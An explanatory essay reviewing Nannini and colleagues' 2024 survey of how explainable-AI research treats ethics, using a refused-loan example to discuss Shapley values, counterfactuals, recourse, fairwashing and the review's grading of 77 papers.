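# Luca Nannini's review of how explainable AI research handles ethics

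## Explainable AI, its ethical claims and the question the review asked

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because some systems are black boxes, which even their builders cannot follow. A deep neural network, for example, may reach its output through millions of small calculations. Papers on XAI often present their methods as a service to ethics, since people can only question a decision that they understand. In *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research* ("the review" below), Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) set out to find how much ethics such papers contain. They graded 77 of them, from those that mention ethics in passing to those that build it into the design of a tool.

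### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank uses a simple rule to decide on loans. An applicant gets one point for every £1,000 of yearly income and loses one for every £1,000 of debt, and the bank lends to anyone with 40 points or more. Someone who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 has 25 points, so the bank refuses. The applicant can read the rule and check the sum, so explaining the refusal takes no special method. Nannini's doctoral thesis, *Explainability in Process Mining* (2024), lists other models that people can read directly, including decision trees, lists of if-then rules and linear regression (a weighted sum of the inputs).

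If the bank replaces the card with a black-box model, someone has to explain the refusal after the fact, often by feeding the model altered inputs and checking its outputs.

A feature-attribution explanation divides the result among the inputs, which the field calls features. One way to do this is with Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The method starts from an average applicant, swaps in the real applicant's features one at a time, records how far each swap moves the score, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order of swapping. If the average applicant earns £42,000 and owes £2,000, the average score on the card is 40, and the refused applicant's shortfall of 15 points splits into 12 for income and 3 for debt. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a similar list of weights by varying the applicant's data, recording the black box's outputs,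 and fitting a simple model to them that holds only near this one case. With either method, the applicant learns that income counted most, but not how much income would have been enough.

A counterfactual explanation supplies that figure by stating how the input would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the bank would have granted at £45,000. (The card gives the same result, since 45 minus 5 is 40.) If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* the model, the task is to find the *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* is "approve". *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) contrasts this "what-if" form with the more descriptive output of LIME and Shapley values. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With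 Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) points out that the search needs only inputs and outputs, so the model stays a black box.

Counterfactuals have the advantage of always being true of the model, according to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), because they rest on its actual predictions, whereas some other methods only approximate it. But they may not be useful to the applicant. A computer search often finds counterfactuals that change many features at once, which makes them hard to follow. The smallest change may also be one the applicant cannot make. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. Our applicant, for example, could also reach 40 points with an income of £40,000 and no debt.

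Algorithmic recourse means telling a person what they could change to get a better decision. Its causal version looks for the set of actions that takes the least effort, accounting for their side effects. For example, a new job may raise someone's income but reduce their years with their current employer, which a lender's model may also use.

### Why XAI papers appeal to ethics, and how an explanation can mislead

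In *The Role of Explainable AI in the Research Field of AI Ethics*, Vainio-Pekka, Agbese and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier survey of guidelines which found that transparency is the most frequent requirement in the literature on AI ethics. They prefer to treat it as a "pro-ethical" condition, something that makes other principles possible. In the loan example, transparency supports accountability because nobody can answer for a wrong refusal until someone has found out how it happened. It bears on fairness because an explanation might reveal that the model relies on gender, or on a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. It also serves the applicant's autonomy, since a person who knows the reasons can contest the decision or plan around it. XAI researchers also hope that customers and bank staff will trust a system more when they can see the reasons for its decisions.

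The law is another reason to make AI explainable. Vainio-Pekka and colleagues read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They add that the right is incomplete because it doesn't require the explanation to be accurate.

A second, simpler model used to explain a black box can be wrong about it, but even an accurate explanation can do harm. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments in which more or better explanations did not automatically improve people's judgement or help them catch errors. Some users become overconfident, while others see a flaw and distrust a system that mostly works. Nannini had earlier told the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that ambiguous or irrelevant signals easily mislead users and that people tend to defer to a machine that appears to give reasons (Mueller, *5 Q's for Luca Nannini, Explainable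 AI researcher*).

Explanations can also be used in bad faith. Nannini describes "fairwashing", the manipulation of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. A bank could do something close to this without saying anything false. If its model penalises certain postcodes, a refused applicant might have got the loan with either a higher income or a different address. The bank can send the counterfactual about income and omit the one about the address.

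Even an honest and complete explanation leaves moral questions open. Accountability also requires a way to challenge decisions, and a bank that explains its decisions but hears no appeals may only create false confidence. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, some of which can't be satisfied together, and no explanation method can settle which of them a lender ought to meet. The review's authors therefore think that XAI needs moral philosophy as well as better algorithms.

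### What ethical theories would ask of the bank

Normative ethical theories are general accounts of what makes actions right or wrong. Nannini and colleagues summarise three and outline what each implies for XAI. The loan example makes these implications more concrete.

A consequentialist judges an action by its results. Classic utilitarians count only the welfare of everyone affected, weighed impartially. On this view, the bank should explain its refusals if doing so leaves people better off overall. Applicants gain when they learn what to change. But some will learn to game the score, and the bank may lose accuracy if it picks a model it can explain. If enough applicants started moving debts between accounts to clear the threshold, a consequentialist could well prefer a vaguer letter.

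A deontologist would object if the vaguer letter misled anyone. Deontology holds that duties make actions right or wrong, regardless of their consequences. For Immanuel Kant, these duties bind every rational agent, and later Kantians stress that we must treat persons as ends in themselves. The bank owes its applicant a truthful explanation because the applicant makes their own decisions. The letter that mentions income but hides the postcode does not meet that duty, even though every word in it is true. Duties can also conflict. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century deontologist, held that an agent must then weigh them case by case, as the bank would have to if a full explanation exposed other customers' data.

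Virtue ethics starts from character. A virtue is a stable disposition such as honesty or benevolence, and Aristotle added practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what a particular situation calls for. Sending every refused applicant the same letter would show little practical wisdom, because someone who has just lost a job needs a different explanation from someone who mistyped a figure. The review's authors write of AI systems that "embody" virtues. It makes more sense to ask this of the people who design the system and write the letters, since the tradition the authors summarise ties virtue to acting for the right reasons and with fitting emotions.

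Applied ethics turns moral theory and principles into guidance for practical cases. Medical ethics is the usual model, and Nannini and colleagues note that its history shows how guidance deduced from theory alone tends to miss the dilemmas of practice. They recommend repeatedly testing principles on real cases and revising them in light of what happens, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In the bank, this would mean asking who needs which explanation. The applicant wants something to act on, while a loan officer needs to know when to overrule the model. A regulator looking for discrimination needs evidence from thousands of decisions, so one applicant's counterfactual is almost no use to them.

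### The authors

Luca Nannini was finishing an industrial doctorate at the University of Santiago de Compostela when the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the review in June 2024. He did the doctorate while working at Minsait, an IT consultancy in the Spanish group Indra. His co-authors, Marta Marchiori Manerba and Isacco Beretta, were computer scientists at the University of Pisa.

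The doctoral thesis is about process mining, which uses the event records in an organisation's computers to reconstruct how its procedures really run. According to the thesis's list of publications, the chapter on ethics reproduces the review, though it applies the three ethical theories to process mining and leaves the classification of papers to an appendix. According to the same list, Nannini was responsible for the review's method, formal analysis and first draft, and all three authors carried out the investigation.

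Nannini now works on European technical standards. He is a senior AI policy and standards specialist at Piccadilly Labs, according to the organisers of a 2026 tutorial (IEEE WCCI's *Operationalizing AI Explainability for EU AI Act Compliance*), and CiTIUS, the research centre in Santiago, lists him as a collaborating postdoctoral researcher. He leads the transparency, accuracy and robustness parts of prEN 18229, a draft standard being developed within the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and co-leads the part on human oversight (StandICT.eu, *Luca Nannini*). The transparency part will contain requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. The draft matters because companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act once the standard is listed in the Official Journal of the European Union (*We Need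 Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026).

### The question and its nearest predecessor

Nannini and colleagues asked about "the extent and depth of ethical discussions within XAI research" and how researchers in the field apply ethical theories or frameworks. The second part is more demanding, because a paper can mention Kant without applying his ideas.

Nannini and colleagues considered the closest earlier work to be a study by Vainio-Pekka and colleagues, a Finnish team who asked what role XAI plays in research on AI ethics. The team used a systematic mapping study, a literature review that sorts a field's research into categories to show where work is concentrated and where it is missing. They searched five databases for papers from 2012 to 2021 whose title or abstract combined a word for AI or robotics with "ethic" or "moral", then narrowed the results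 in steps.

| Step | Papers left |
| --- | --- |
| Search results | 221,363 |
| After filters for year, language, document type and peer review | 49,333 |
| After a first screening of abstracts | 7,048 |
| Without duplicates | 4,411 |
| On AI ethics, available in full and of adequate quality | 2,192 |
| With empirical data | 503 |
| Related to XAI | 142 |

The Finnish team found that 142 of the 503 empirical papers on AI ethics, or 28%, were related to XAI, and concluded that XAI is a significant focus of the field. (The exclusions they tabulate would leave 172 papers, not 142, but the discrepancy arises before the last step and does not affect the 28%.) The figure depends on a broad definition of XAI. Because the field has no agreed boundary, the team also included papers on algorithmic bias and responsible AI. Only 62 of the 142 had XAI or transparency as their main subject, which is about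 12% of the 503. Bias was the most common theme, at 46% of the 142, and many of those papers were about correcting skewed datasets, which does not explain an AI system to anyone. Six papers dealt mainly with accountability. Well over half of the 142 proposed a new technical, mathematical or design solution.

These numbers measure how often XAI comes up in research on AI ethics. They don't measure how well researchers reason about ethics, which was not the team's aim. The team wanted concrete, actionable issues, so they excluded 1,653 theoretical papers, including philosophical ones. Nannini and colleagues instead started from XAI research, kept both theoretical and empirical papers, and asked what part ethics plays in that research and how deep the discussion goes. They found that XAI papers that bring up ethics mostly acknowledge its importance without analysing it. About two thirds of the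 77 papers fell in the two shallowest grades.

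## What the graded papers do with ethics

Nannini and colleagues filtered the results of their literature search down to 77 papers and gave each a grade, from A for a passing mention of ethics to E for building ethics into the design of an XAI tool. Most papers in grades A and B mention ethics only in the abstract or introduction. According to the review, these researchers use ethics to motivate their work or connect it with real-world applications, almost always alongside legal issues. They introduce explainability as a principle of AI ethics, then present a method without saying how it serves that principle. A grade A paper might state only that ethical issues matter in XAI, while a grade B paper might add that systems should be transparent and fair, without discussing what that would require in practice.

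In the papers below, the ethical argument changes the conclusion, though sometimes by less than the authors suggest. By contrast, a paper on a faster way to compute Shapley values might open by saying that people who are refused loans deserve an explanation, but its method, tests and conclusion would be the same without that remark.

### Medical ethics and opaque diagnoses

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, ask whether clinical decision support systems, which help doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments, have to be explainable. The paper is in grade E, the deepest. Many of the first reasons it gives for explainability are practical. For example, a model developed at Mount Sinai hospital was very good at picking out high-risk patients from X-rays but did much worse elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the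 X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive-care patients. An explanation method could have shown the developers this mistake before clinical testing.

If that were the whole case, explanation would be a kind of quality control, and a sufficiently accurate system could do without it. Amann and colleagues go further by applying the four principles of biomedical ethics set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress:

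- **Autonomy:** Patients have to understand a treatment to consent to it. Some care more about reducing their suffering than about surviving longer, and they can't tell which of these an opaque system favours.
- **Beneficence (doing good):** A doctor who disagrees with an opaque system has little basis for deciding which of them is right, and may follow the machine to avoid blame.
- **Non-maleficence (not doing harm):** Doctors already use some treatments without knowing why they work, so one might think that proven performance is enough. The authors reply that this does not excuse doing without an explanation when one is possible.
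- **Justice:** Explanations can help people find and correct discrimination, such as the bias against people of colour that other researchers found in a medical system.

The paper concludes from the principles that explainability is a requirement, not just a useful feature. The argument from autonomy supports this best, because a more accurate system may still pursue a goal that the patient does not share. The argument from justice is weaker, since a hospital can also look for bias by comparing error rates between groups. The reply about harm supports only a duty to explain where possible. In its legal discussion, the paper accepts performance alone where no explanation is available, which is hard to reconcile with calling explainability a requirement.

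Philosophers also disagree about whether the four principles are enough. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) supports adding a fifth, explicability. Critics had objected that explicability is subordinate to the other four and so can't be a principle like them.

Amann and colleagues expect explanations to strengthen doctors' trust as well. Narayanan and Tan (2023), whose paper is in grade C, see a conflict between explanations and trust. As Nannini and colleagues summarise their argument, engaging with an explanation takes a deliberative attitude, while trust implies an unquestioning one. So a doctor who checks the reasons for every recommendation is not trusting the system. A doctor could adopt the two attitudes in turn, studying explanations for a few months and then relying on the system, but would then miss later errors that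 explanations might have revealed.

### Advice that a refused applicant can use

In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, another grade E paper, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that algorithmic recourse provides recommendations, not explanations. "You would have got the loan if you were younger" explains a refusal but gives the applicant nothing to act on. Conversely, advice to pay off a debt may work even if age counted far more in the decision. The applicant then does not learn the main reason for the refusal, and the advice may hide discrimination.

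They judge recommendations using the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first developed. It assesses people's lives by what they are really able to do and be, such as being healthy or educated. Resources alone are a poor guide because people differ in what they can do with them. Someone with depression may need more resources than someone else to be equally motivated. Satisfying preferences isn't the right aim either, since people may prefer things they have no way of getting. On this view, a recommendation gives an applicant recourse only if that applicant could carry it out.

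In the loan example, the refused applicant could qualify by earning £45,000, or by earning £40,000 and clearing the debt. An algorithm that searches for the closest counterfactual compares these options by how much the figures would have to change. But a parent of a small child may be unable to do either this year, yet able to do one of them once the child is at school.

The theory therefore changes what a recourse algorithm should look for. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite a survey in which only 16 of 60 algorithms try to offer diverse recommendations, and most work on diversity measures it by the distance between counterfactuals. They would instead vary how long the recommendations take and how many resources they need. They also want user studies to check how well the options match what people can really do, rather than how much people trust the system. The list should stay short, because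 too many options can make it harder to act on any of them.

A varied list helps when the bank knows little about the applicant. Tailoring the advice more closely would require personal information, perhaps about health or family, that many applicants would not want to give a lender.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien assume that recourse is desirable and ask only how to do it well. Sullivan has since become more critical, arguing with Kasirzadeh in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that recourse explanations have ethical downsides and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. But the capability account is still used. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) presents it as one of two moral foundations for recourse.

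### An explanation that hid a sexist decision

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021), also in grade E, tests how well explanations reveal discrimination. Developers increasingly choose explanations by trying them out on users. John-Mathews proposes that they also test for "denunciatory power", an explanation's capacity to reveal an unethical decision to the person who reads it.

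In the experiment, 800 people imagined that an algorithm had refused them a 26-month loan of €1,500. For half of them, the algorithm used gender, and the case was a woman from a real dataset whom the model refused but would have accepted as a man. For the other half, it did not use gender. Within each half, a quarter got no explanation. The others each saw a points table, a chart of Shapley values or two counterfactuals.

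| Explanation | Critical comments: gender not used | Critical comments: gender used | Wanted to contest: gender not used | Wanted to contest: gender used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points table | 35% | 51% | 39% | 55% |
| Shapley chart | 44% | 55% | 43% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 39% | 38% | 20% | 37% |

With the Shapley chart, people rated the sexist decision as significantly less fair and trusted it less. The points table significantly increased critical comments. Counterfactuals didn't significantly change any of the measures. This was likely because they covered only the amount and length of the loan, which an applicant can change, so participants read the same two sentences whether or not the algorithm used gender. According to one, the algorithm would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000. A counterfactual about gender would have exposed the problem. The experiment is therefore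 evidence only against counterfactuals that are limited to actionable advice.

Among people who faced the sexist decision, 55% of those given no explanation criticised it, compared with 38% of those shown counterfactuals. A bank that only wanted fewer complaints would choose counterfactuals and could unintentionally hide discrimination. Judging explanations by their denunciatory power reverses this ranking, so the ethical requirement changes which explanation counts as best.

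The result for the points table deserves less weight. In the sexist version printed in the paper's appendix, the applicant's seven entries add up to 243, above the pass mark of 210, but the sheet gives a total of 201 and leaves gender out of the sum. If participants saw this version, some may have been complaining about the arithmetic.

Readers' reactions also differed by education. In John-Mathews's pooled results for the points table and the Shapley chart, the share of people with higher education who wanted to contest the decision rose from 47% to 78% when the algorithm used gender. Among the rest, it rose only from 32% to 36%. John-Mathews suggests that independent experts could audit algorithms without relying on users' reactions, or developers could test the denunciatory power of their explanations on many kinds of people.

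### Counterfactuals about race and gender

John-Mathews found the sexist case by asking what the model would have decided if the applicant had been a man. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021, grade D), Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that such questions always make sense. They imagine Nora, who earns $40,000 and can't get a mortgage. One explanation is that she would have got it if she had earned $60,000, and another is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina.

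To evaluate a counterfactual, we decide which facts to hold fixed, change the fact in question and work out what follows. This is fairly easy with income. With ethnicity, it is unclear whether a Nora of another ethnicity would have the same name, or would have grown up in the same neighbourhood or gone to the same school. If being Latina is partly a matter of such things, a Nora who differs only in ethnicity may not be a coherent possibility. Philosophers often evaluate counterfactuals by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, but similarity is vague, and different ways of judging it can give opposite answers.

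The same problem affects counterfactual fairness, a popular mathematical test of whether a decision is fair to an individual. Suppose a person has a protected attribute *A* = *a*, such as race, and other features *X* = *x*. The decision is fair if every possible prediction would have had the same probability had *A* taken any other value *a′*. To apply this seemingly neutral formula, someone has to decide what race is and which of the person's other features depend on it. Kasirzadeh and Smart still accept some uses of counterfactuals, and they offer tenets for using them so that developers make these choices and value judgements explicit.

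An auditor can still change "female" to "male" on an application form and see whether the model's output changes. This test of the software is enough for John-Mathews's example, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the applicant if she had lived as a man, since her job and credit history might have been different too.

### Do the grades fit the papers?

Nannini and colleagues define grade E as building ethics into the design and development of XAI tools, and they require a theory or framework. Amann and colleagues assess whether explainability is needed and build no tool. John-Mathews tests existing methods and names no established ethical theory. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien don't build a tool either, but they set standards for what developers should optimise, which could reasonably count as a contribution to design.

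The grading scheme explains part of the mismatch. Besides writing definitions, the authors scored papers on measures such as ethical depth and focus on ethics, and set numerical thresholds for the grades. The thresholds for grade E require top scores on both measures but don't require a tool, so Amann and colleagues' paper could meet them without meeting the grade's written definition. The paper fits the written definition of grade C, which is for systematic analysis with no explicit link to tool design, but the thresholds for C cap the focus score at 3 out of 5. A paper that is entirely about ethics and builds nothing therefore fits no grade. Kasirzadeh and Smart's paper has a similar problem with grade D, which is for papers that propose tools or techniques, because it proposes tenets.

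Some grades at the bottom look too low. The review names the papers in grades C to E but not those in the two lowest grades, A and B. Nannini's thesis repeats these lists and gives no further grades. The lists omit two philosophical papers. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, disputes the principle that AI should be explicable, and Kim and Routledge (2022) defend a right to an explanation on the basis of trust. Both appear in the review's table of papers that discuss major ethical theories. The lists for C and E match the review's counts for those grades, and the list for D names ten papers although the review counts only nine, so if both papers were among the 77, they must have received an A or a B. Such low grades are hard to justify for sustained arguments about whether anyone is owed an explanation.

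Nine of the 19 papers in that table are missing from the lists for grades C to E. Some may only name a theory, in which case a low grade could be right.

Fifty of the 77 papers, or 65%, have a grade of A or B. If Robbins's paper and Kim and Routledge's moved above B, the share would fall to 62%, and if all nine did, it would fall to 53%. Twelve papers would have to move up before A and B lost their majority. The doubts about the higher grades affect only the review's claim that about 20% of the papers, those in grades D and E, integrate ethics into the design of XAI systems. Moving Amann and colleagues, John-Mathews, and Kasirzadeh and Smart down to C would cut that share from 19% to 16%. These papers are not a random sample, so we can't estimate from them how many of the other grades are wrong. Still, most papers would count as treating ethics briefly even if a fair number of grades were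 wrong, and papers that build ethics into a tool are probably even rarer than the review suggests.

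## The authors' recommendations, the objections and what other surveys suggest

Nannini and colleagues call the papers in grades A and B "ethics-acknowledging" research and think it can do harm. A bank that adopts a method from such a paper could cite the paper's opening remark about fairness as evidence that its lending is fair, although nobody has checked. The authors liken such research to corporate ethics programmes, which critics accuse of legitimising what a company already does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls unsupported claims of this kind "ethics bluewashing".

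The review does not show how often this happens, because its authors graded papers and did not follow what companies did with them. They also mention that some AI journals may give philosophy little room, which would be a more innocent reason for shallow ethics.

### What the authors recommend

Nannini and his co-authors want XAI researchers to choose an ethical theory deliberately and work out what it requires of their system. Few researchers seem to do so. The authors searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 409 XAI papers that mention general words such as "ethics" or "moral" in the title, abstract or keywords, but only four when they searched for the names of theories, such as deontology and care ethics.

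Nannini and his co-authors say a consequentialist would measure the harm a system might do as well as its accuracy, though they concede that nobody can foresee every bad outcome. They say a deontologist would put following rules and complying with regulations first, and warn that this could leave too little room for context. This is a narrow version of deontology, since a Kantian would object to a misleading letter even if it complied with every regulation.

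The authors also want guidance for particular settings, because the aims of XAI conflict. A full explanation of a refused loan may conflict with privacy or expose the lender's trade secrets, and the right balance for a bank may be wrong for a hospital. They want experts, users and the people affected to help write the guidance. In a separate paper on EU law, *Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem* (2024), Nannini, Alonso-Moral and colleagues use an AI hiring system as their example and conclude that developers have to customise explanations to stay within the limits of confidentiality and proportionality.

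Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) offer similar guidance in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. They tell designers to ask who needs an explanation, what that person needs explained and how to deliver it. They recommend Shapley values and LIME for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for auditors, the staff who use the system and the people it affects. A refused applicant would therefore get a counterfactual. But in John-Mathews's experiment, counterfactuals limited to actionable advice hid a sexist decision from people in this position, while the Shapley chart helped them notice it. Choosing the best explanation therefore also requires deciding what the reader should be able to do with it.

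Finally, Nannini and colleagues recommend teaching ethics to XAI researchers through courses and workshops, and working more closely with other disciplines. They want the teaching to include non-Western traditions and care ethics, which starts from relationships between people who need care and people who give it. To illustrate grade E, the authors imagine a team that builds an XAI tool on care ethics and shows how it meets four standards: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. In the bank, attentiveness might mean noticing that an applicant has just lost a job, and responsiveness might mean finding out whether the letter helped and rewriting it if it didn't. The authors also cite work on ubuntu, a southern African tradition in which people become persons through their relations with others. A bank guided by ubuntu might consider how a refusal affects the applicant's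 family as well as the applicant.

The case for broader teaching is reasonable, but the review's figures do little to support it. The authors list virtue ethics among the less represented theories, yet they counted 10 papers that discuss it, compared with 6 for deontology and 13 for consequentialism. Their search terms did not include any non-Western tradition, and they excluded papers not in English, so they could not measure how much XAI research draws on non-Western traditions.

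### How Nannini's other work attempts this

Half a year before the review appeared, Nannini had tried to derive a case for XAI from one moral theory. XAI researchers often describe explanation as a right. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, think that duties come first, since a right has no effect unless someone has a duty to honour it. They take their account of duty from Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, and use a loan application as an example. Their argument runs as follows:

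1. A moral duty connects someone who owes something with someone who can claim it. A loan applicant can claim fair treatment, and the bank's employee owes it.
2. The claim has authority only if both people would accept it in either role. An applicant who demands fair treatment must agree that, as the employee, they would owe the same to others.
3. Two parties can therefore share a duty only if they could swap places and can give each other reasons.
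4. An AI system cannot swap places with an applicant. It does not justify its conduct by moral norms as people do, and it does not face death or insecurity. The duty stays with the employee.
5. An employee who approves the recommendation of an opaque system can give no reason except that "the AI said so". The employee is then acting as an instrument of the system.
6. An explanation lets the employee see what the recommendation rests on, and adopt those reasons or reject them. XAI has moral value because it helps people to keep their duties to each other.

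The fifth step is the most doubtful. The employee could say that the system has predicted defaults accurately in thousands of past cases, which is a real reason and one the employee might accept if the roles were reversed. Brand and Nannini could answer that a track record contains nothing about this applicant, who can't use it to point out that someone mistyped a debt. This is a good answer, but it depends on the applicant getting the explanation, and Brand and Nannini concentrate on what the employee understands. Where a bank automates the whole decision, no employee is in the position they describe.

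Brand and Nannini also admit that practice falls short of the duty. The duty requires truthful explanations, and researchers still dispute whether methods that explain a black box after the fact can provide them. Studies of users often take place in simplified laboratory settings, without workplace pressures such as a manager who wants a quick decision. Legislators ask for explanations without saying what would be sufficient. Brand and Nannini suggest that developers, ethicists and users design explanations together, that researchers observe organisations over long periods, and that independent testers judge XAI systems by criteria such as relevance and completeness.

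In later work, Nannini moved closer to practical guidance. Nannini and Huyskes (2025), in *Nullius in explanans*, treat explanations as a source of risk. They review the literature to identify technical risks in the robustness, fairness and evaluation of XAI systems. An explanation lacks robustness if, for example, a trivial change to an application produces a very different list of reasons. They add risks from the setting, including weak security, unclear accountability and the ways people receive and misread explanations. Their risk assessment has several layers, each with strategies an organisation can use to intervene, manage the system and document it. They call the framework theoretical and discuss it through a conceptual case study, so there is no evidence yet that using it would improve an organisation's explanations.

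### Whether researchers need a theory

Nannini and colleagues warn that nobody can simply deduce practical guidance from moral theory. Yet under their written thresholds, a paper can reach grade C or above only if it mentions an ethical theory or framework. Suppose a team interviews people refused by a bank, learns that many misread the bank's letter, and keeps revising its tool with their help. This is close to the back-and-forth between principles and cases that Nannini and colleagues recommend. But if the team's paper named no framework, it could get no higher than B, the grade below C.

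The authors could reply that a framework need not be a grand theory. They accept the four principles of biomedical ethics and the capability approach, and researchers can use either without deducing everything from one rule. They also seem to have applied the threshold loosely, since they gave John-Mathews's paper an E although it names no established theory. But then the written rule is wrong, and asking what the ethical argument changes in the paper would fit their own view better.

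Another objection is that someone who invents a faster way to compute Shapley values can reasonably leave ethics to others, just as a chemist who synthesises a drug does not write the consent form. Most XAI researchers appear to do this already. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, while Nannini and colleagues found only 409 there that mentioned general words such as "ethics". The two teams searched at different times and with different terms, but the gap is far too large to be explained by those differences alone.

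Researchers can fairly leave ethics to ethicists as long as their papers claim no ethical benefit. A researcher who says that a method will make lending fairer should either support the claim or drop it, and dropping it requires no knowledge of philosophy. Leaving ethics to others is harder when the method itself includes a moral choice. A programmer writing a search for the closest counterfactual has to define "closest", and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's work on recourse implies that this definition affects which advice applicants receive. An ethicist consulted after the software is in use may be too late to change the definition.

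### Whether explanations help anyone

A paper can apply a theory carefully and still propose a tool that helps nobody, so Suh and colleagues looked for papers that had tested their explanations on people. Among their 18,254 papers, they found 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

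That figure is almost certainly too low, because it counts the roughly 18,000 papers outside the 253 as having run no test. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" followed closely by one such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but it did not include the very common term "user study". Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers in which one in five had evaluated with users, nearly thirty times their own figure. The finding that 109 of the 237 papers had no such test is more reliable, because the team read those papers.

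Many of the tests researchers do run are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers do not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, trace the trouble to unclear goals. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve and 11% included a user study. When the team checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. That is accurate enough to show that new methods dominate, but the two 11%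 figures are rough because the 12% error rate is larger than either.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and fewer than a third because rigorous research supported it.

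One possible objection is that XAI could advance by trial and error, with theory following later, as deep learning did. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see progress as predictions became more accurate, whereas XAI has no such measure. They propose a checklist for judging whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model, describes a real use and evaluates the method with the intended users.

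A bank could satisfy every item on this list and still have a bad goal. It could define its goal as fewer complaints from refused applicants and test its letters on real customers. John-Mathews's results suggest that letters that hide discrimination might meet that goal best. The lack of testing is probably the more widespread problem in XAI research, because it affects papers that never mention ethics. But researchers who do test will still need an ethical argument to decide which results count as success.

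### Whether ethics requires explanations at all

XAI researchers who turn to ethicists for that argument will find them divided. Freyer and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers that take a position on whether AI systems that support medical decisions must be explainable. Seventeen said they must. The other 27 rejected a general requirement, although ten of these said explanations might be necessary in some circumstances, depending, for example, on the risk to the patient.

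Much of the dispute is about whether demanding explainability holds AI to a double standard. Critics argue that AI shouldn't face a stricter test than drugs, which doctors may prescribe even when nobody fully understands them. Defenders of explainability answer that an AI system's good results are more likely to have a misleading cause, as with the Mount Sinai model. Critics reply that clinical trials and regular audits can catch such errors too.

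The two sides also disagree about consent. Defenders say that patients can't share in a decision that neither they nor their doctors understand. Critics point out that patients already consent to treatments without a full causal explanation, and think telling them the risks and benefits is enough. Some of those who distrust methods such as LIME would do without explanations, while others, in three of the 17 papers in favour, would allow only models that people can read directly.

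The count shows that the question is open, but not which side has the better arguments. It also doesn't represent 44 independent opinions, since one philosopher, Hendrik Kempt, co-wrote three of the 27 papers against a general requirement. Papers among the 77 that the review graded disagree too. Amann and colleagues defend the requirement, while Theunissen and Browning argue that hospitals should instead give patients good grounds for relying on the system. XAI researchers would therefore not learn from deeper ethics whether medicine needs their tools, but they could learn what a tool has to do. A tool that supports consent must make sense to patients, while one that catches misleading patterns can be as technical as its developers like.

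Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further than most of these critics, arguing that methods such as LIME and Shapley values have no ethical value in any field, though they may give scientists ideas to test. If people can check an output, they don't need the explanation. A biopsy, for instance, shows whether a mole is cancerous, whatever the algorithm's reasons were. When people can't check the output, as when an algorithm picks the best candidate for a job, they need to judge its reasons, and an explanation method that is itself opaque can't be trusted to report them. Robbins compares using such a method to asking outsiders to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting them speak to the committee. Robbins recommends avoiding black boxes wherever people need to understand a decision.

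Robbins does not discuss the review, but Robbins's argument challenges the review's remedy. If the argument is right, adding moral theory to papers on these methods would be wasted effort, and the ethical course would be to use a different kind of model.

Robbins's argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Biopsies check the moles that the algorithm flags, but a patient whose mole it wrongly clears may never have a biopsy. Robbins also leaves out counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check. To test the claim that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the bank only has to enter that figure. Even Shapley values can be useful, as they were in John-Mathews's experiment. Robbins is right, however, that a model can combine harmless-looking facts into a substitute for gender or race, so a chart that does not mention gender doesn't prove that the model ignores it.
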